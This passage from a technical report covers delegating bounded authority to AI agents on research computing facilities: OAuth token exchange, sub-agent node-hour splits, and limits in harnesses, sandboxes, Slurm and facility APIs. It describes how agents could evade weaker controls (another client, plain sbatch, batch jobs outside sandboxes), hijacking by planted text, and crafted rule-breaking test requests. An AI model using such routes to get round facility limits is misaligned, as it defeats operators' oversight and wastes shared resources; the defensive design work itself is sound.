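| Rich Authorization Requests | A published internet standard; each facility must define its own types for jobs and files |
| Rich Authorization Requests within MCP | An extension, according to *Least Privilege MCP Tool Calls*, and not part of the core specification |
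| Standard checks on the settings of MCP tool calls | A first draft from February 2026 |
| Counter-offers and limits that span several requests | No standard in MCP or RFC 9396; a facility would design its own |

Research facilities are at an early stage in negotiating what agents may do. Purdue RCAC publishes MCP servers that give agents information about its clusters, but describes them as prototypes. At the Genesis event, agents submitted jobs through facility APIs on Frontier, Polaris and NERSC's machines. The agents had trouble telling stalled jobs from running ones, so before a facility lets agents negotiate for more time, it should make sure they can tell whether they need it.

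## Delegating limited authority to jobs, sub-agents and other facilities

Grant G-2093 is an entry in the facility's records. Before a service acts on the agent's request, it needs proof that the grant exists and covers that request, which an access token can supply. Issuing a token is a form of delegation, which means passing part of one's authority to another party in a way that services can check. The agent may then need to delegate further, to a sub-agent, to a job that runs after the agent's token has expired, or to a second facility that has no record of the grant.

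### From a grant to a token

OAuth's procedure for this is token exchange, in which a program gives the login service one token and receives another. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), define the request and the reply. For the chemist's agent, the exchange could work like this:

1. The agent's software sends two tokens to the login service. The subject token represents the chemist, and the actor token represents the agent.
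2. The same request names the service that will receive the new token and the scopes the agent wants.
3. The login service checks both tokens, then looks up G-2093 and confirms that it names this chemist and this agent. The facility has to add this lookup, because the standard knows nothing about grants.
4. The login service returns a new token, which the agent presents to the facility API.

The new token would contain fields like these:

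```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.cluster.example",
  "aud": "https://api.cluster.example",
  "sub": "chemist-5521",
  "act": { "sub": "repair-0417" },
  "scope": "jobs:submit jobs:read",
  "grant": "G-2093",
  "exp": 1796671800
}
```

The subject (`sub`) is the chemist and the actor (`act`) is the agent. The expiry, stored as a count of seconds, is 19:30 UTC on 7 December 2026, an hour after issue. The facility adds its own `grant` field so that the API can find the limits on nodes, hours and folders.

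Someone who stole the chemist's token could try the same exchange, so the login service should make the agent prove its own identity first. The chemist's token can also carry a `may_act` field naming who may act for the chemist. If the field names only repair-0417, the login service can refuse everyone else.

An agent should request a separate token for each service. Jones and colleagues explain that a request listing several scopes and several services covers every scope at every service. If an agent used a single request for permission to submit jobs on the cluster and delete temporary files in an archive, it would also be requesting permission to delete files on the cluster.

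### What impersonation leaves out of the record

If the agent sends only the chemist's token, the new token names only the chemist. Jones and colleagues call this impersonation. The service can't distinguish the agent from the chemist, although the token can still have narrow scopes and a short life. An impersonating agent therefore doesn't necessarily have more power than one with delegated authority. The difference shows up in the logs:

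| Type of token | Log entry |
|---|---|
| Delegation | repair-0417, acting for chemist-5521, submitted job 88120 |
| Impersonation | chemist-5521 submitted job 88120 |

Impersonation works with older services that only support user accounts, including most clusters. Even delegation by token can turn into impersonation at the last step, when the API passes the job to a scheduler that runs it under the chemist's account. At that point, the API should write the agent's identifier and the grant number into the job record, because otherwise the accounting logs will list only the chemist.

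The standard lets each login service decide whether to name the actor. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, points out that existing standards don't define a consistent way to describe actors across different kinds of token, or to state each actor's type. Two facilities could therefore both use the `act` field today and fill it in differently. The draft proposed a common format, but that version expired on 1 November 2026.

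### Proxy certificates, SciTokens and WLCG tokens

Grid computing had a way to delegate authority before OAuth existed. A physicist submitting a job created a proxy certificate by generating a new key pair and signing the new public key with their own private key. The job carried the proxy, and a storage server in another country could follow the signatures back to the physicist. A program holding a proxy could sign another one for the next program without contacting the original issuer.

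This was convenient when work passed through several services, but an ordinary proxy let the job do everything the physicist could do on the grid, which was closer to impersonating the physicist than to granting authority for one task.

The Worldwide LHC Computing Grid (WLCG), which processes data from CERN's particle collider, has been moving from proxies to tokens. WLCG (2022) published a tentative timetable for the change. Tokens in the format WLCG first published in 2019 can carry groups, capabilities or both. A group identifies the holder as a member of, say, an experiment's data team, and the storage server determines what members may do. A capability here is a permission that specifies the allowed operation directly.

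SciTokens, a related system from the United States, also puts permissions in the token. According to *Token based authorisation* (2025), a TNC25 conference talk, physicists have started work on a single format to align SciTokens, WLCG tokens and the AARC guidelines. The group doing this work, the GUT Profile WG, gives the example `storage.read:/dune`, which lets the holder read files under one experiment's folder. This pattern would suit the file permissions in G-2093 but not the 48 node-hours, because a storage path doesn't get used up. Services also have to interpret paths identically, since a careless check might let a token for `/dune` open `/dune-private`.

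### Audience restriction and the confused deputy

A confused deputy is a trusted service that someone induces to misuse its own authority. In the classic example, a compiler had permission to write to a computer's billing file so that it could record charges. A user without that permission told the compiler to put its debugging output in the same file, and the compiler overwrote the bills.

Suppose the facility runs a plotting service whose account can read every project's results. Planted text causes the chemist's agent to ask the service to plot a file from another project. The agent can't open that file, but the service can, so the service returns the plot.

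The plotting service should use the caller's authority instead of its own. It can exchange the agent's token for one that the file store accepts. The new token still names the chemist and the agent, so the file store refuses the request because G-2093 doesn't cover the other project. Jones and colleagues give an example of such an exchange in which the new token lasts one minute.

Audience restriction prevents a related misuse, in which whoever controls the plotting service uses the tokens it receives to submit jobs. The job API at CSC, Finland's national computing centre, applies this restriction by accepting only tokens issued specifically for it.

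A hijacked agent is also a confused deputy, but its token has the right audience, so checking the audience won't stop it from wasting node-hours through the API it's supposed to use. The facility has to rely on the limits in the grant.

### Splitting 48 node-hours between two sub-agents

The chemist's agent has two theories about why the simulation failed. It starts sub-agent A with 30 of the 48 node-hours to try a smaller time step, and sub-agent B with the other 18 to try an older version of a library.

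If the agent only mentions these numbers in its instructions, either sub-agent could use all 48. Giving both a copy of the parent's token has the same problem. Each one needs its own token, tied to a smaller grant that the facility records under G-2093:

| | Sub-agent A | Sub-agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Node-hours | 30 | 18 |
| Largest six-hour job | 5 nodes | 3 nodes |
| Writable folder | `/water/run12-repair/a` | `/water/run12-repair/b` |
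| Expiry | Same as G-2093 | Same as G-2093 |
| May create sub-agents | No | No |

The login service should subtract both shares from the parent's balance before it issues the tokens, leaving the parent with no node-hours. If the parent had already used eight of its 48 node-hours on a test, only 40 would remain, and the service would reject a request to split 48.

This subtraction has to happen in one place. A parent could narrow a folder permission by itself, as the holder of a grid proxy could sign another proxy, because two sub-agents can read the same folder without using it up. If the parent delegated node-hours this way, it could sign the same 30 over to each sub-agent. Each share would look valid by itself, but the two sub-agents could use 60 in total.

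Sub-agent A might still try to get more authority than it was given. RFC 8693 doesn't require a new token to be narrower than the old one, so the login service needs its own rule that a new token can never exceed the recorded grant. Proof of possession should stop A from using B's token, but only if A can't read B's key. Two sub-agents inside one program share its memory, so splitting authority between them is useful for accounting but adds little security. Running them under separate accounts would make the split much more secure.

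Unused time can move between the two if the facility records the change. If B finishes after using 10 node-hours, its remaining 8 go back to the parent, which could then raise A's limit from 30 to 38 without changing the total. Raising the total above 48 would require changing the original grant.

A's token would name the chemist as the subject and A as the actor, with the parent agent nested inside the actor field so that anyone investigating later can see the chain of delegation. Jones and colleagues say that services must ignore earlier actors when deciding what to allow, so the nested entry doesn't give A the parent's permissions or subject it to the parent's limits. All of A's limits therefore have to be in its own grant.

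### When the token expires before the job starts

Sub-agent A submits a six-hour job on five nodes at 18:30, using its whole share. Its token expires at 19:30. The job waits 14 hours in the queue, starts at 08:30 the next morning and finishes at 14:30, while G-2093 is still valid.

The job can still run after the token expires, because the API checked the token at submission and the scheduler doesn't need it. But if the job has to send its results to an archive at 14:30, a token it has carried since the previous evening will no longer work.

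High-energy physics experiments have this problem on a far larger scale, because they run millions of jobs and transfers a day. WLCG's *Token Lifetime for Queued Scenarios* (2025) describes jobs that can spend hours or days in a queue and hours or days running, with access tokens that last minutes. The slides reject long-lived access tokens because WLCG's rules don't allow them, and warn that refresh tokens could overload the service that issues them.

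The chemist's job needs 20 hours from submission to completion, but WLCG (2020) recommends a lifetime of 20 minutes for an access token and allows between five minutes and six hours. Of the limits that Hardt and colleagues set, only the 25 hours allowed for tokens that services check with the issuer is long enough. If the job queued for 20 hours instead of 14, it would need 26 hours and exceed that limit too.

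There are three ways to keep the job authorized:

| Option | How it works | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renewal by a broker | A trusted service keeps a refresh token and gives the job a new one-hour token when needed | A stolen access token soon expires | The broker stores many long-lived credentials, and jobs may fail if it does |
| A longer token | The job carries a token that lasts up to 25 hours | Simple, with no extra service | A thief may have a day to use it, and a long queue can outlast it |
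| Authority held by the scheduler | The scheduler stores the grant number and runs the job without a token | The job carries nothing to steal | It doesn't give the job access to outside services |

The broker should keep the refresh token on its own server. Hardt and colleagues advise against moving refresh tokens between infrastructures with user data, so a job script shouldn't contain one. They also discuss rotation, in which each refresh token works only once. If a thief uses the token first, the broker's next attempt fails and exposes the theft, although rotation can revoke a legitimate token by mistake.

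WLCG's concern about load probably matters less for a single facility. The Harvard cluster received roughly three jobs a second, and a broker would only have to serve those that call outside services.

A long-lived token is safer if it permits very little. ATLAS, one of the large experiments at the collider, has used tokens that last several days but cover only one file each, so someone who stole one could reach only that file. *Token Transition common aspects* (Litmaath, 2024) reports that up to 4.3 million of these tokens existed at once without problems. The minutes of a WLCG meeting describe a riskier choice by CMS, another experiment, which was using tokens that lasted 4.5 days and had broad permissions.

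For the chemist's job, the scheduler should hold the authority to compute, and a broker should issue a token for the upload at 14:30 that covers one folder in one archive. The published token lifetimes weren't designed for this case. The Token Trust & Traceability WG (2025), a group of research security specialists, noted that a data token needed at the end of a job fell outside the guidance from Hardt and colleagues. A facility can therefore depart from the recommended lifetimes if it can explain why.

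Revoking a token has no effect on a job already in the queue, so if someone withdraws the grant, the scheduler also has to cancel the job.

### Rules, accounts and revocation across facilities

Suppose the water project also has time at a second facility, where the nodes have more memory. The first facility can't commit another organisation's node-hours, so the agent needs a separate grant from the second. The second can still rely on the first for evidence of who the chemist and the agent are.

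Each facility's rules apply on its own machines. An agent allowed to work overnight at one site might have to stop and ask for permission at another, and data that moves between them should meet both sites' rules. *Policy and good practice* (Groep, 2026) describes a security baseline that research services can share. It requires them to keep logs for at least 180 days, follow a common incident-response framework and tell affected users when they restrict access. Following the baseline would help staff trace an agent across sites, but its twelve points don't settle whether an agent may submit jobs unattended.

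The facilities also have to recognise that two accounts belong to the same person. The chemist might be `water12` on one cluster and `u5521` on another. A facility that uses Globus can match one of the chemist's linked identities to a local account. Email addresses are a poor substitute because they change and institutions sometimes reuse them. Agent names can also clash, since another facility could have its own repair-0417. Combining the name with the address of the login service that issued it distinguishes the two agents.

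Identity linking can still fail mid-task. ALCF documents an error that occurs when a program requests a token with a Globus identity that isn't linked to the one it used before. The user has to delete the saved tokens and log in again. An agent that hits this error at night should stop rather than search the file system for a working credential.

Revocation doesn't spread between facilities by default. Jones and colleagues describe a token exchange as a one-time event that creates no close link between the old token and the new one. If the first facility revokes the agent's token, a token the agent has already obtained from the second facility may keep working until it expires. The facilities can shorten this period by using short-lived tokens and notifying each other of revocations, but each must also deal with its own queued jobs.

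American laboratories discussed these problems at a January 2026 workshop with 100 participants from eight Department of Energy facilities and two allied ones. *Agentic AI for User Facilities* (Hellert, Abramov and colleagues, 2026) reports support for giving an agent a subset of its user's permissions instead of treating it as privileged automation. Participants considered delegation for long workflows across facilities a key unsolved challenge. They wanted persistent agent identities, delegation chains and auditable logs within 6 to 18 months.

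### The American Science Cloud

The American Science Cloud (AmSC) is the Department of Energy's attempt to connect its laboratories' computers, data and AI models for the Genesis Mission. Its common facility API comes from the department's Integrated Research Infrastructure (IRI) programme. According to AmSC's *IRI-API*, programs can use the API to manage jobs and files, check whether machines are available and look up allocations. An agent could therefore send the same kind of request to several facilities.

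More than 180 people tested this at a hackathon from 7 to 9 April 2026. Corley describes a demonstration on Polaris, an Argonne supercomputer, in which a researcher asked Claude Code to train a model on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The agent wrote the training script, logged in to the IRI API and Globus, transferred the files, submitted the job, monitored it and fetched the results. This took less than two minutes, and the model was 99.3% accurate. In another demonstration, an agent moved a program from Frontier to Polaris and fixed six runtime errors, and the training run took 55 minutes.

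A team connected its Claude set-up to the IRI API on NERSC's Perlmutter supercomputer and was running materials calculations about two hours later. The team managed the jobs through Discord, a chat service. Corley also lists Frontier among the machines where agent-driven job submission worked, but gives no details of a job there.

The demonstrations show that agents can operate the APIs, including on production systems, but they are much weaker evidence about delegation. Corley doesn't report how often agents failed, what limits their tokens carried, or whether the logs distinguished agents from users. It is also unclear who in the Discord chat could give the agent orders.

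Corley listed several gaps to close before October. These are the three that most affect delegation, with what other documents show about each:

| Gap in May 2026 | Effect on an agent | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Separate accounts at each facility | It can't use one token everywhere | A July guide still described login through AmSC's identity service as a future option for Globus |
| Manual approval lists | It has to wait for staff to add its user | Project leaders can approve members in an AmSC portal, but only approved Genesis teams can join |
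| Unreliable job status | It may mistake a stalled job for a running one | ALCF's API has seven job states, but none means "stalled" |

AmSC had planned to demonstrate a unified login across several supercomputing sites within its first three months, according to slides from its January webinar. On 18 May, Childers (2026) reported in *Intro to AmSC for HEP* that access still relied on Globus and an approval list, and was limited to Department of Energy laboratories. The July guide, DOE's *Globus Tools* (2026), is the clearest dated evidence of what happened after May.

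The sign-on system has progressed since it was first planned. AmSC's *Getting Started*, an undated guide, lists Argonne, Berkeley, Oak Ridge and SLAC logins that researchers can use, and offers an AmSC account to people from other institutions. Either login gets a person into the platform, but facilities won't necessarily all accept the same token. The public documentation doesn't show whether AmSC met its October target.

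The centres' APIs also handle tokens very differently. OLCF's *Get a Token* describes the API at Oak Ridge's computing centre, where a token belongs to a project.

| API | Whose authority a request uses | Token lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| ALCF's IRI API | A user who has logged in with ALCF credentials | 48 hours, with renewal for up to seven days |
| OLCF's own API | A shared project account | The user chooses an expiry when creating the token |
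| NERSC's own API | A client with its own private key | About 10 minutes |

Argonne's 48-hour token lifetime is nearly twice the longest that Hardt and colleagues recommend. Argonne's published examples also use the same token to submit jobs and delete files. If file operations are open to the user, an agent that only needs to resubmit a simulation could therefore receive a token that can also delete the simulation's results.

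At Oak Ridge, the project account limits a job to one project but doesn't identify who submitted it. OLCF's *Overview* contains a draft policy that makes the person who generated a token responsible for its use. It also says that only project members with OLCF accounts may use the project's tokens, but doesn't specify whether an agent working for a member may use them. OLCF warns that the API is an early release and unsuitable for production work.

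According to OLCF's *Tokens*, any valid token can revoke itself, so an agent could give up its access when it finishes instead of leaving a working token behind.

### Academy's agents at several sites

Academy is an open-source system for running agents that cooperate across research facilities. It gives each agent its own Globus Auth identity and a mailbox on a central message service called the exchange. Messages can wait in the mailbox while a supercomputer is down for maintenance.

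When a user launches an agent, Academy gives it a delegated token, which the agent swaps for a refresh token (Kamatar, Pauloski and colleagues, 2025, *Empowering Scientific Workflows with Federated Agents*). If the user revokes the delegated token, the refresh token and all access tokens derived from it become invalid. Academy's message exchange checks that each access token belongs to the mailbox's owner and caches the result for 60 seconds, so a revoked agent can keep sending messages for up to a minute.

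This gives Academy the link between tokens that RFC 8693 leaves out, but the token controls access to the exchange, not to the supercomputers. A revoked agent would lose contact with the other agents, while its process and any queued jobs could continue under the local account that started them.

Kamatar and colleagues tested Academy on a search for materials that capture carbon dioxide. Six agents divided the work between Argonne's Aurora and Polaris supercomputers and Chameleon, a research cloud. One agent generated candidate molecules, and another simulated structures to see which were stable. Some of their batch jobs lasted only 60 minutes, and the agents kept requesting new ones as the old ones ended. Kamatar and colleagues define agents broadly. These agents followed programmed control loops, so the test provides little evidence of how a language model would use the same access.

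Academy's permissions were also coarse. It could allow or block an agent's communication through the exchange, but it could not let an agent request simulations without also letting it cancel them. Kamatar and colleagues planned finer controls.

Agents4Science's *Federated Agent Execution*, a guide to using Academy on the department's supercomputers, says that agents authenticate once and can then use resources anywhere in the federation. This seems inconsistent with the separate accounts on Corley's list. A single login may be enough for agents to exchange messages, but each facility still has to provide an account and decide how much computing the agent can use. For the chemist, Academy could carry messages between sub-agents at two sites, while each site kept its own grant and count of node-hours.

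## Enforcing limits on login nodes, schedulers and facility APIs

Grant G-2093 lets the chemist's agent spend 48 node-hours, use up to eight nodes per job and write to one folder. These limits work only if software rejects requests that exceed them. A facility can put that software in six places, some of which are much easier for an agent or its user to bypass than others.

### Six places to enforce a limit

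The table runs from the easiest limit to avoid to the hardest.

| Where | Example | How an agent or user could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | A file tells the agent to keep heavy work off login nodes | The model overlooks the rule or follows planted text instead |
| Client settings | Claude Code refuses to read private SSH keys | The user installs another client |
| Check before each action | A script inspects every proposed command | Another client, or a command that hides what it will do |
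| Operating-system isolation | The agent sees only one writable folder | A batch job that runs outside the sandbox |
| Scheduler | Slurm stops starting jobs at 48 node-hours | Charging the job to a different account |
| API server | The server rejects any job over eight nodes | Submitting from a shell instead |

The client is the program, such as Claude Code, that runs the commands the model generates. Instructions, settings and checks before each action work only if the user runs a client that loads them. The operating system, scheduler and API server enforce their limits with any client.

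The API server is the hardest enforcement point to avoid only if the agent has no other route to the machine. An agent with a shell can bypass the API and submit jobs with Slurm's `sbatch` command, which leaves the scheduler as the only firm limit on computing.

Weak limits are still useful, because most agents don't try to get around them and a clear instruction prevents many accidental errors. But a facility shouldn't rely on them to protect anything valuable. The University of Vermont sets defaults for Claude Code on the computers it manages, and warns that they cover well-known files and folders but don't guarantee that sensitive data is out of the agent's reach.

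### The USC harness

The University of Southern California (USC) combines the three weakest kinds of limit in a "harness", which its computing centre, CARC, describes in *AI Coding Agents* (2026). CARC installed the harness on the login and compute nodes of the university's two clusters, Discovery and Endeavour. It takes effect whenever someone starts Claude Code or Codex, and users don't have to set anything up.

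The harness begins with a rules file that the model reads in every session. The file explains what each file system is for, how storage quotas and software modules work, how to check a Slurm account before submitting, and which files to leave alone. CARC describes this file as guidance and doesn't expect it to stop a determined agent.

A second file contains fixed permission settings that allow some actions, deny others and make the client ask the user about the rest. For example, the client can't read the user's private SSH keys or write to system files. The settings also disable the mode that skips approval requests. The root account owns the file, so users can't loosen the rules in the supported client.

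The last part is a script called `precheck.sh`, which runs before each shell command or file action. It reads the command or path, then blocks the action, allows it or asks the user, and records the decision in an audit log. Unlike a fixed list, the script can take into account where the agent is running and whose data it is about to change.

| Proposed action | Answer |
|---|---|
| Start a parallel program or Jupyter server on a login node | Block, and tell the agent to use a Slurm job |
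| Run a destructive command on another group's project directory | Block, even if file permissions would allow it |
| Run `python script.py` on a login node | Ask |
| Submit a job with `sbatch`, or send code elsewhere with `git push` | Ask; the user sees the job script before it goes to Slurm |
| Edit files, or run routine git and module commands | Allow |

The rule about other groups' data is especially useful, because it can protect folders with careless permissions before anyone has corrected them.

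CARC tested the script before release, but checking the text of a command can't reveal everything the command will do. The script also prompts for approval of job submissions without counting node-hours. If the agent put 200 submissions in one loop, the chemist could approve them all with a single answer.

CARC also points out that users can install their own copy of the client, which wouldn't load the harness. It says a hard cluster-wide boundary would also need network and credential controls, and it publishes instructions for setting them up. The harness therefore suits cooperative users whose agents make mistakes, and the facility needs other limits for everyone else.

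### Isolating the agent with the operating system

A sandbox restricts the agent's programs regardless of the model's output. For the chemist's repair, the facility could start the agent in a container with two project folders. The failed run, `/water/run12`, would be read-only, and `/water/run12-repair` would be writable. If the agent tried to delete last month's results, the command would fail because their folder wouldn't exist inside the container.

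The restrictions must also apply to every program the agent starts. NERSC warns that a sandbox is much weaker than it appears if test programs or build tools can run outside it. On a cluster, the main gap is batch jobs, as it is with Codex's built-in sandbox. The facility can close this gap by running the agent's jobs in the same kind of container, or under a separate system account that can access only those two folders.

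Linux can also limit how much of a machine someone uses. On the login nodes of its Perlmutter supercomputer, NERSC limits each user's processes to a combined 30 GB of memory and 12.5% of the processor capacity. The system slows processes that reach the processor limit and may kill those that exceed the memory limit. This protects other users from a runaway agent, but if the agent uses the chemist's account, the two share one limit and the agent can slow the chemist's session. A separate account for agents would prevent this.

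Lentner argues that agents make existing risks happen faster without making them larger, and that mature centres already have most of the protection they need. That is largely true of overload but less true of deleted files. Lentner's slides list user confirmation and root-squash as protections against deletion. The root-squash setting stops an administrator of one machine from having administrator rights on the file server, but an agent running as the chemist doesn't need those rights to delete the chemist's files.

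### PegasusAI Studio

PegasusAI Studio builds isolation into a website where researchers use agents to write and run scientific workflows. Thareja, Rynge and colleagues (2026), in *Pegasus AI Studio*, describe the public version, which runs on the Jetstream2 research cloud. A session works like this:

1. The researcher logs in through CILogon with a university account.
2. The platform starts a separate container for that researcher and attaches their saved home folder.
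3. It issues a new token for HTCondor, the scheduler that Studio uses. The token identifies the researcher, and the platform replaces it at the start of every session.
4. The agent runs inside the container under the researcher's account, so its jobs carry the researcher's identity.
5. The agent's requests to a language model pass through a gateway. The gateway prefers open-weight models on research clouds and uses a commercial model only if those fail.

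A filter in front of the gateway checks for prompt injection and removes access tokens from the text before it reaches a model. An institution can also change its researchers' models in one place instead of adjusting each agent.

The agent can edit files in the researcher's workflow and data folders without asking. It must ask before writing anywhere else in the home folder, because it could otherwise change its own permission settings. It always needs approval to submit a workflow, even if the researcher has turned off confirmation for routine commands.

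These approval rules are settings in each coding agent, so they are weaker than the container and the scheduler token, which the platform controls. Approval is also a poor way to limit resource use because one workflow can contain hundreds of jobs. In one of the case studies, a reanalysis of gravitational-wave data, a single run had 350 jobs. The agent's jobs are indistinguishable from the researcher's in the scheduler's records.

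The evidence comes from workflows that the developers chose. In the most demanding case, a workflow to reconstruct the first black hole image had failed twice. The agent found that three software containers were missing, rebuilt them with the user's approval and resubmitted the workflow. All 55 jobs then succeeded, less than an hour after the first failure.

Thareja and colleagues acknowledge that the cases don't measure how much effort Studio saves, and that most users so far have been its developers or collaborators who already knew the workflow system. The cases also don't show whether the controls would stop an agent that tried to exceed its limits, or how often the filter catches planted text. A version for campus clusters has run only on a three-node test system with three test users.

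### Limits in the scheduler

The scheduler handles jobs from every route, including the shell, a website and an API, so it is the best place to limit total computing. Slurm can attach limits to a user's membership of an account, or to a "quality of service" (QOS), a named set of rules that a job runs under. Slurm has no built-in way to represent a grant, so the facility would have to create a QOS for G-2093 and restrict the agent to it.

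SchedMD's *Resource Limits*, from the company that develops Slurm, describes the settings that the facility would need:

| Slurm setting | What it limits | Value for G-2093 |
|---|---|---|
| `GrpTRESMins` | Total use by past and present jobs | 2,880 node-minutes (48 node-hours) |
| `MaxTRESPerJob` | Size of one job | 8 nodes |
| `MaxWallDurationPerJob` | Length of one job | 6 hours |
| `MaxSubmitJobsPerUser` | Jobs queued or running at once | 2 |

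Slurm doesn't enforce these limits until an administrator turns enforcement on. It also gradually reduces the usage it has recorded, so an agent that had used its 48 node-hours could get some of them back. Setting the `NoDecay` option on the QOS prevents this. When limits of the same kind exist in several places, Slurm usually applies the first one it finds, so staff should check that the grant's QOS doesn't override the project's own limit.

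The agent also must not be able to charge its jobs elsewhere. If it runs under the chemist's system account, it can submit jobs under the chemist's usual QOS. Giving the agent its own system account prevents this and makes revocation easier. According to SchedMD, removing a user from a Slurm account immediately cancels all their running and waiting jobs under that account, whereas lowering a limit does not affect running jobs.

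A facility could manage a separate QOS for every task if it had only a few long-running agents. A facility that issues thousands of grants would do better to track them in the API server, with a broader scheduler limit as a backstop.

### Replacing the shell with a "submit job" operation

An agent with shell access can achieve the same result in many ways. It could run `sbatch run.sh`, put the node count in a variable, or write a Python program that submits jobs in a loop. A checker has to work out what each version will do. In a typed operation, the agent fills in named fields, such as eight nodes and six hours. The server multiplies them and compares the result, 48 node-hours, with the grant.

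Liu, Herath and Petersen (2026) describe ASCEND, a system for running agents on university clusters from a researcher's laptop. Its `hpcrun` tool takes a job as a set of fields and checks it against the site's rules. They tested the tool on 30 requests designed to break those rules. Some hid a violation in an environment variable or after six megabytes of padding, and others used a line break in the job's name to inject scheduler options. The tool rejected 29 and held the other for approval because it asked for 10 node-hours, above the limit of eight.

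The tool also refused 3 of 14 legitimate requests, each time because it treated a comment or document describing a forbidden action as the action. Using typed operations therefore doesn't avoid the difficulty of reading code if the checker also searches the programs that the job will run.

In a small comparison by Liu and colleagues, ASCEND didn't help agents write better requests. The agent using it and a general coding agent with the same site documentation each produced correct submissions in all ten attempts. The check is therefore valuable for rejecting bad requests from confused or hijacked agents.

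ASCEND's main weakness is that agents don't have to use the check. The agent keeps an ordinary shell, and the researcher owns the policy files. All four research cases that Liu and colleagues report used plain `sbatch`. The node-hour limit also applies to each request separately, so 200 jobs of seven node-hours each would all fall below the approval threshold and could use 1,400 node-hours in total.

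Oak Ridge's Secure Scientific Service Mesh (S3M), the facility API described earlier, runs the check on the facility's side. *Secure API-Driven Research Automation to Accelerate Scientific Discovery* (Skluzacek, Prentice and colleagues, 2025) explains that S3M checks the user's identity, project and access to the requested machine before a request reaches Slurm. It also logs the request and compares it with the project's allocation. *Enabling Seamless Transitions from Experimental to Production HPC for Interactive Workflows* (2025) adds that S3M limits how quickly clients can send requests. This would slow an agent that submitted 200 jobs, but wouldn't cap the resources those jobs used.

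| | ASCEND's `hpcrun` | S3M |
|---|---|---|
| Where the check runs | In tools under the researcher's control | On the facility's gateway |
| Can the agent avoid it? | Yes, by using `sbatch` | Only if it also has a shell or another route to Slurm |
| Account that runs the job | The researcher's | The project's shared account |
| Spending check | Each request separately | Each request against the project's allocation |
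| Status | Public code; check tested offline | Early release, for testing only |

OLCF's *Compute* lists separate typed fields for the account, nodes and time limit in an S3M job request. It also lists a read-only permission for agents that only need to monitor jobs. But the job script field accepts any shell code. The server can use the typed fields to cap the job's size, while file permissions and isolation have to control what the script does. If compute nodes allow it, the script could submit more jobs, which is another reason to keep a limit in the scheduler.

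OLCF also supports single-use tokens. These would suit the one resubmission that a chemist might approve before going home, although the server would still have to check the job's size. NERSC restricts the network addresses from which each client can call its API, so a stolen key would be hard to use from elsewhere.

Agents can use S3M to exchange messages as well as to submit jobs. *Exploring the Genesis Platform Capabilities to Accelerate Scientific Discovery in OPAL* (September 2026) described agents on the Genesis platform doing this with agents on Frontier. Both sides connect outwards to a message service that requires a token, so neither has to open its network to incoming connections.

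An agent can do less with narrower operations. The LARA tool on Fugaku accepts only fixed job templates, which makes its limits easy to enforce, but an agent can't use those templates to repair an unfamiliar program. In one ASCEND case, an agent profiled and rewrote parts of a 12,693-line simulation program, which it couldn't have done with only a "submit job" operation.

Purdue's MCP server offers typed operations for submitting and cancelling jobs, but also a general `run_command` tool. The typed operations are convenient but don't restrict the agent, which can do the same things through `run_command`.

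A facility can keep most of the flexibility by separating work on code from job submission. The chemist's agent could have a full shell inside its sandbox to read the failed run, edit code and compile it. The sandbox would have no access to Slurm, so the agent would have to submit jobs through the API, which checks them against the grant.

### When an agent submits 200 jobs

Suppose the agent misreads an error and submits the same repair job 200 times. Each job requests eight nodes for six hours, or 48 node-hours. Together they would use 9,600 node-hours, but the project has only 500.

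If the project's balance is the only limit, ten jobs run and spend 480 node-hours. The remaining 20 aren't enough for an eleventh, so 190 jobs wait. If the grant's limit also applies, one job runs and 199 wait, leaving the project with 452 node-hours. With the limit of two queued or running jobs from the table above, Slurm would reject most of the others immediately instead of queuing them.

Slurm counts node-hours in both cases, and the result depends on a setting called `safe`. With this setting on, Slurm starts a job only if enough node-hours remain for it to run to its time limit. If the first job crashes after 15 minutes, it has used two node-hours, and the grant has 46 left. The second job can't start because it requests 48. Without the grant, all 200 jobs could start and crash in turn, wasting 400 node-hours.

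Other ways of counting give very different results. Suppose 320 nodes are free, enough for 40 of the jobs to run at once:

| How the facility counts | What happens | Node-hours spent |
|---|---|---|
| Slurm, with `safe` | 10 jobs finish | 480 |
| Slurm, without `safe` | 40 jobs start, and Slurm kills them all after about 94 minutes | About 500, with no finished job |
| Any positive balance lets a job start | At least 40 jobs finish | At least 1,920 |
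| The facility updates balances once a day and lets queued jobs continue | All 200 jobs may finish | Up to 9,600 |

The last two methods are in use. Sulis' *Account budgets*, from a British university cluster, warns that many small jobs can push a budget far below zero because each job can start whenever the balance is positive and then runs to completion. The Ohio Supercomputer Center's *Limiting charges with budgets* calls the centre's budgets a soft limit. The centre updates them once a day, and an exhausted budget prevents new submissions without stopping jobs already in the queue.

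These methods work well enough when people submit jobs by hand and staff can correct an occasional overspend, but an agent can fill a queue in minutes. Even before agents, SURFsara, a Dutch computing centre, noted that daily accounting could come too late to prevent gross overspending, since its jobs could run for up to five days.

The agent also needs to know why its jobs are waiting. NCSA's *Job Accounting* explains that a job without enough balance shows the reason `QOSGrpBillingMinutes`, and that other waiting jobs from the same project can cause this. An agent that mistakes the delay for a stalled job might submit more copies, so the facility's instructions should tell it to stop and report the message.

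### How simultaneous submissions defeat a careless counter

An API server that counts node-hours itself can make a different mistake. Suppose it reads the balance, approves the job and then writes the new balance, as separate steps. Two requests that arrive together can both pass:

| Step | Request A | Request B | Recorded balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Server reads 48 | | 48 |
| 2 | | Server reads 48 | 48 |
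| 3 | Server approves the job and writes 0 | | 0 |
| 4 | | Server approves the job and writes 0 | 0 |

The two jobs can use 96 node-hours, but the agent's recorded use is only 48. If the server read the balance for all 200 requests before updating it for any of them, it would approve every one.

A check without a reservation has the same flaw even if the requests arrive minutes apart. An undated page from UC San Diego describes a cluster that confirmed an account had enough credit before scheduling a job, but didn't charge the account at that point. On such a cluster, each of the 200 jobs could pass the check individually, because each needs only 48 of the project's 500 node-hours.

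The remedy is to subtract the cost before the job can run. University of Maryland's *Allocations and Job Accounting* describes a system that deducts a job's maximum cost when it starts and corrects the charge when it ends. For an API, the server should reserve the cost even earlier, at submission:

1. The agent sends the job with a unique request number.
2. The server calculates the maximum cost from the nodes and hours requested.
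3. In a single database operation, it subtracts 48 node-hours if both the grant and the project have at least that much left. Otherwise it refuses the job.
4. It sends the job to Slurm. If Slurm rejects the job, the server returns the 48 node-hours.
5. When the job ends, the server returns whatever it didn't use. A one-hour run on eight nodes would return 40.

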